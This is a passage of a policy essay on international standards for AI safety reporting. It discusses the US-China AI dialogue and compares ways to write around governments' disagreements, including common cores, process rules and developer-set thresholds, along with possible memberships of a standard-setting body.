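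During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) gives the Chinese account). They announced more details after Xi's visit to Washington in September, but they use different names for it. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Days earlier, Trump had told the UN that "super intelligence" sounded much better than "artificial intelligence", according to Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address*. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, but the following Monday China's foreign ministry spokesman called the talks the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue".

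The name may reflect little more than Trump's taste. But if it were used in a standard, a duty to report on "super intelligence" might cover far fewer systems than a duty to report on AI.

By November, the plans for the dialogue included sharing testing methods, which a standard-setter could use directly, as well as setting up an alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The results of the two presidents' meeting in Shenzhen that month are less certain. Bessent announced afterward that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Trump again opposed "globalist regulation" in Shenzhen, but he also said that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according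 to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The two remarks are compatible if he meant national rules.

With the great powers this far apart, and many other countries wanting a stronger international body than Washington will accept, Drezner's typology predicts a sham. The Delhi Declaration of February 2026 comes close. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* reports that the United States joined 91 countries and international organisations in endorsing it, including China and the EU, at the same summit where Kratsios rejected global governance. The declaration is not binding, so the United States could sign without giving anything up. (A weak text can still be useful if governments later add to it, but it doesn't tell a developer what to report.)

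Technical work has survived better than talk of governance, partly because governments renamed it. In June 2025, the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the commerce secretary complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. That December, the international network of safety institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United States remained a member. A reporting body might also keep American support more easily if it described its job as measurement.

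Kratsios also left some room for a private body. In the speech that rejected global governance, he announced an initiative for "industry-led" standards on AI agents. A standard-setter whose rules bind nobody until a government endorses them is more like that initiative than like a UN regulator.

Companies make some of these decisions themselves. Anthropic chose not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing before release, and no British law required it to. Fladgate describes the decision as a first for a major model.

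### Three ways to write around the disagreements

A common core with local additions works best where governments already agree. California, the EU and China all cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control in some form, so those subjects could form the core, while the EU could add fundamental rights and China could add content. The weakness of this approach is that a new member can shrink the core but not enlarge it, because the core contains only what every member accepts. If a fourth country accepted only weapons and child safety, the core would shrink from three subjects to weapons alone.

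This core would exclude discrimination even if most members wanted to include it. The standard-setter could offer an optional module on discrimination, so that countries that wanted one would at least use the same one. But each added module raises the cost of filing, and in countries that required only the core report, a company could cite that report as proof of safety.

Rules on process avoid the need to agree on results. Roberts and Ziosi recommend that the established standards bodies write such rules, concentrating on well-understood management practices and leaving new testing methods to faster organisations, such as safety institutes and industry consortia. For the hiring tool, a process rule could require the developer to state which groups it compared, who reviewed the results and what it changed. The rule would work in both the United States and Britain because it doesn't depend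 on the four-fifths ratio. It would also last longer than a certificate for a particular model, which some interviewees feared would lose its value soon after issue.

But a developer could follow every step, discover that its tool shortlists women at half the rate of men, record a decision not to change it, and still comply. Readers would learn that the company had checked the tool, but perhaps not what it found. Including both shortlisting rates in the report would fix much of this without forcing either country to accept the other's legal test. Governments would still have to agree on which groups to compare, which is contentious. A list that made sense in Britain might leave out caste, a serious omission in India.

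The easiest rule to agree on is that each developer reports against its own stated threshold, as California's act more or less requires. No government has to accept anyone else's definition of danger, and a broken commitment is easy to identify if it was precise. But developers' reports can't be compared with each other, and the rule rewards lax thresholds. Developer A, whose threshold is a tripling of success, has a cleaner report than the more cautious B. A could also raise its threshold just before a result that would have crossed it.

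The standard could limit the damage by requiring raw results next to the threshold and, for at least a year after any change, the previous threshold as well. Anyone could then apply B's threshold to A's results. This would work well for A and B, which ran the same trial, but it wouldn't help with D. The standard-setter would therefore eventually have to choose some of the tests as well, which would revive part of the argument this design was meant to avoid.

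### Three possible memberships

Whether governments can agree on a test or a threshold depends partly on which ones take part. Fort compared three groups that could develop standards through their AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. The first is the original signatories of the Seoul Declaration of May 2024: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The second either adds China to those signatories or includes only the United States and China. The third and largest is open to every country, as the ISO and IEC committee is. Fort rated the groups on how quickly they could respond to changes in AI, how widely others would accept their work and how much expertise they would have.

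| Membership | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul signatories | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| All countries | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability, the study of how models work inside |

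The ratings are Fort's judgement from 2024, and some are out of date. Fort described the Seoul signatories as reasonably like-minded, with a shared commitment to civil liberties. Since then, the United States has rejected global governance and criticised policy that focuses on safety, while the EU has kept regulating. The signatories might still agree on how much help with a biological weapon is too much, but they would struggle to agree on discrimination. The group also has no Chinese member to explain how DeepSeek or Alibaba would apply the threshold.

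The pairing of the United States and China has held up better. Fort thought it would suit plans for responding to incidents, because these could build trust without requiring shared values. The two governments have since chosen an incident channel as one of their first joint projects. Fort also suggested that the two countries might meet alone, because she expected China to be reluctant to join a forum made up mostly of American allies. That would be quick but would leave out Australia, whose government has the most obvious reason to want a low trigger.

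The global group probably deserves less than its high rating for legitimacy. A country that sends one delegate, abstains on most votes and can't keep up with the drafts has not consented in any strong sense, and the interviews suggest this is common. The group's expertise rating could improve if safety institutes advised their national delegations, as Fort proposes.

Fort thinks the three memberships could be pursued at the same time. The Seoul group could write a standard quickly and then submit it to the ISO and IEC committee, with the institutes keeping the work consistent across all three. A private standard-setter could also draw on them, taking the biological threshold from the small group and the incident trigger from the talks with China. But countries that joined only when a text reached the full committee would find it hard to change, even though they could vote on it, especially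 if developers had already built their reports around it.
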